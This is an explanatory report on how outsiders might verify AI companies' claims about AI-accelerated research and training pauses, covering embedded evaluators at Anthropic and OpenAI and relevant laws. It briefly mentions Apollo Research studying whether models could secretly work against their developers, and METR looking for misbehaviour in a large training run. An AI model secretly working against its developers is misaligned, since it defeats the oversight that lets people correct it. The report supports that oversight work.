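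METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. A large increase in research staff could still explain part of it, so an assessor would also have to subtract the effect of hiring. AI would be the leading explanation for any acceleration that remained, though a lucky discovery could also explain it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

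The evidence that would distinguish AI's contribution from a human breakthrough is often the most secret. Anthropic once used interviews with the staff involved to attribute a jump in capability to advances that people had made without much help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that this evidence was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would help competitors. Outside reviewers received more detail. For claims like this one, the public can hope at best for a trustworthy person who has seen the evidence and is allowed to say whether it supports the claim.

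### A check on a pause

A pause is easier to check than uplift, because training a large model uses a lot of physical equipment. The developer would first have to state which runs would stop, which would continue and what would end the pause. An assessor could then use three kinds of record:

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of chip use | Which jobs ran, when and on how many chips | Chips rented elsewhere, and training labelled as something else |
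| Training checkpoints, the saved copies of a model | Whether a particular model changed during the pause | Runs that the developer did not list |
| Power draw | Whether a data centre's total activity fell | What the chips were doing |

Reinforcement learning makes the logs hard to interpret because models spend much of this training attempting tasks, which looks similar to serving customers. An assessor would need to see whether the results were used to update the model, and the checkpoints could help show this. The developer could give the assessor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it. If the run was paused, the last fingerprint before the pause would match that of the model from which training resumed.

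An electricity supplier can provide power readings without relying on the developer. But a company that pauses can use the freed chips for other work, as OpenAI probably did during its pauses. If 100,000 chips use 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, stopping them would cut demand by 150 megawatts, an obvious drop of a quarter at a site that normally uses 600 megawatts. If the company used the chips to serve customers instead, the meter would show almost no change even though the pause was real.

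The records are more useful when compared with each other. If a site's power use implied that 100,000 chips were busy and the logs accounted for only 60,000, the developer would have to explain the other 40,000. A company trying to hide a run would need to falsify several records consistently, and some of its employees would know. Nobody outside OpenAI made such a check during its 11-day pause in September, although a visit of a few days with access to the logs and checkpoints would probably have been enough to confirm the pause.

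Even a perfect check would confirm only that training had stopped. Researchers could still use existing models to plan the next run, so the laboratory might lose less time than the pause lasted.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

METR's access comes closest to what these checks would need. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

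These terms are better than those for METR's November estimate of how much research had accelerated. The earlier terms let Anthropic remove most of the best evidence. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that work on the estimate was separate from the embedded evaluators, so METR has not yet shown how the new terms work for a finding that sensitive. METR also has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Not knowing the architecture could make it harder to judge algorithmic progress, since a better architecture is one way to get more from the same computing power.

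Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. Those in its lowest tier of access carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has also hired Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for work such as testing whether models behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

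Anthropic seems to have relaxed its terms for evaluators during the negotiations. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

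The companies have good reason to fear leaks. An evaluator who works at one laboratory could carry its methods to another, even unintentionally. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But a company could also use confidentiality as a pretext for removing an awkward finding, so the right to dispute redactions in public is valuable.

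METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. This makes it more financially independent than Faculty, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, could reduce that dependence a little, because it is authorised to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for Anthropic's August risk report.

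### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed.
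- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee's remark can therefore guide Apollo's research, but it will rarely become public evidence by itself.

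In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give assessors access like an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that these short projects give them much less, since they cannot read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. He also points out that none of the projects will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The projects also will not measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does, or confirm a pause. METR's access to checkpoints from the largest run would help confirm a pause if OpenAI widened the task.

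Evaluators can learn less from interviewing a developer's employees if those employees think a frank answer could get them fired. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

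### What the law can require

Embedded evaluators need the company's permission, which it can withdraw. Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028. An auditor with access to whatever it reasonably needs could ask for chip logs or a sample of research tasks, at least where the developer's own safety policy depends on them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for accelerating research, so an audit of how the company applied it would have to examine internal automation. An audit of a developer whose policy has no such threshold might not cover automation.

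California and New York require no equivalent audit. California's SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. That should shorten delays like the one over Medicare if the incident meets the law's definition.

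The European Commission can demand information from developers that offer general-purpose models in the European Union, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts some models used purely for a company's internal processes. A developer could argue that this covers an unreleased model that only helps its researchers, the kind that matters most for claims about automation.

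The White House accord of September calls for companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI counts its four agreements towards that commitment, so a company can evidently meet the commitment as it interprets it without an audit of automation.

The arrangements differ in who pays, who controls publication and what they cover:

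| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may publish | Internal automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | METR, with narrow redactions | Covered; Anthropic plans to let evaluators monitor its index |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic approves reports from new evaluators | Not part of the announced work |
| OpenAI's four assessors | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | The assessors, with redactions and other limits | Not measured |
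| Illinois audit | The developer | The attorney general can read the report | Covered where the developer's policy depends on it |
| California and New York | No outside audit | The states receive reports and decide what to release | California receives summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU information requests | The Commission | The Commission, while protecting trade secrets | Models used only internally may be exempt |
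| White House accord | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company |

Employees could expose a false claim without waiting for an audit, but the law protects them only in certain circumstances. SB 53 covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They may report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators, so employees who confide in them have less protection than those who go to the government.

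The California law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Falsely claiming to have paused a dangerous training run could break that rule, and a covered employee could report it. Exaggerating the share of code written by AI probably would not break it, because that is not a statement about risk.

Securities law may be the better route for reporting a false automation figure. The SEC accepts reports of statements that mislead investors, protects whistleblowers from retaliation, and pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. The rules cover private companies that sell shares to investors as well as listed ones, so they apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees would still need to show that the figure was false or misleading, which is much easier if the company has published a precise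 definition of it.
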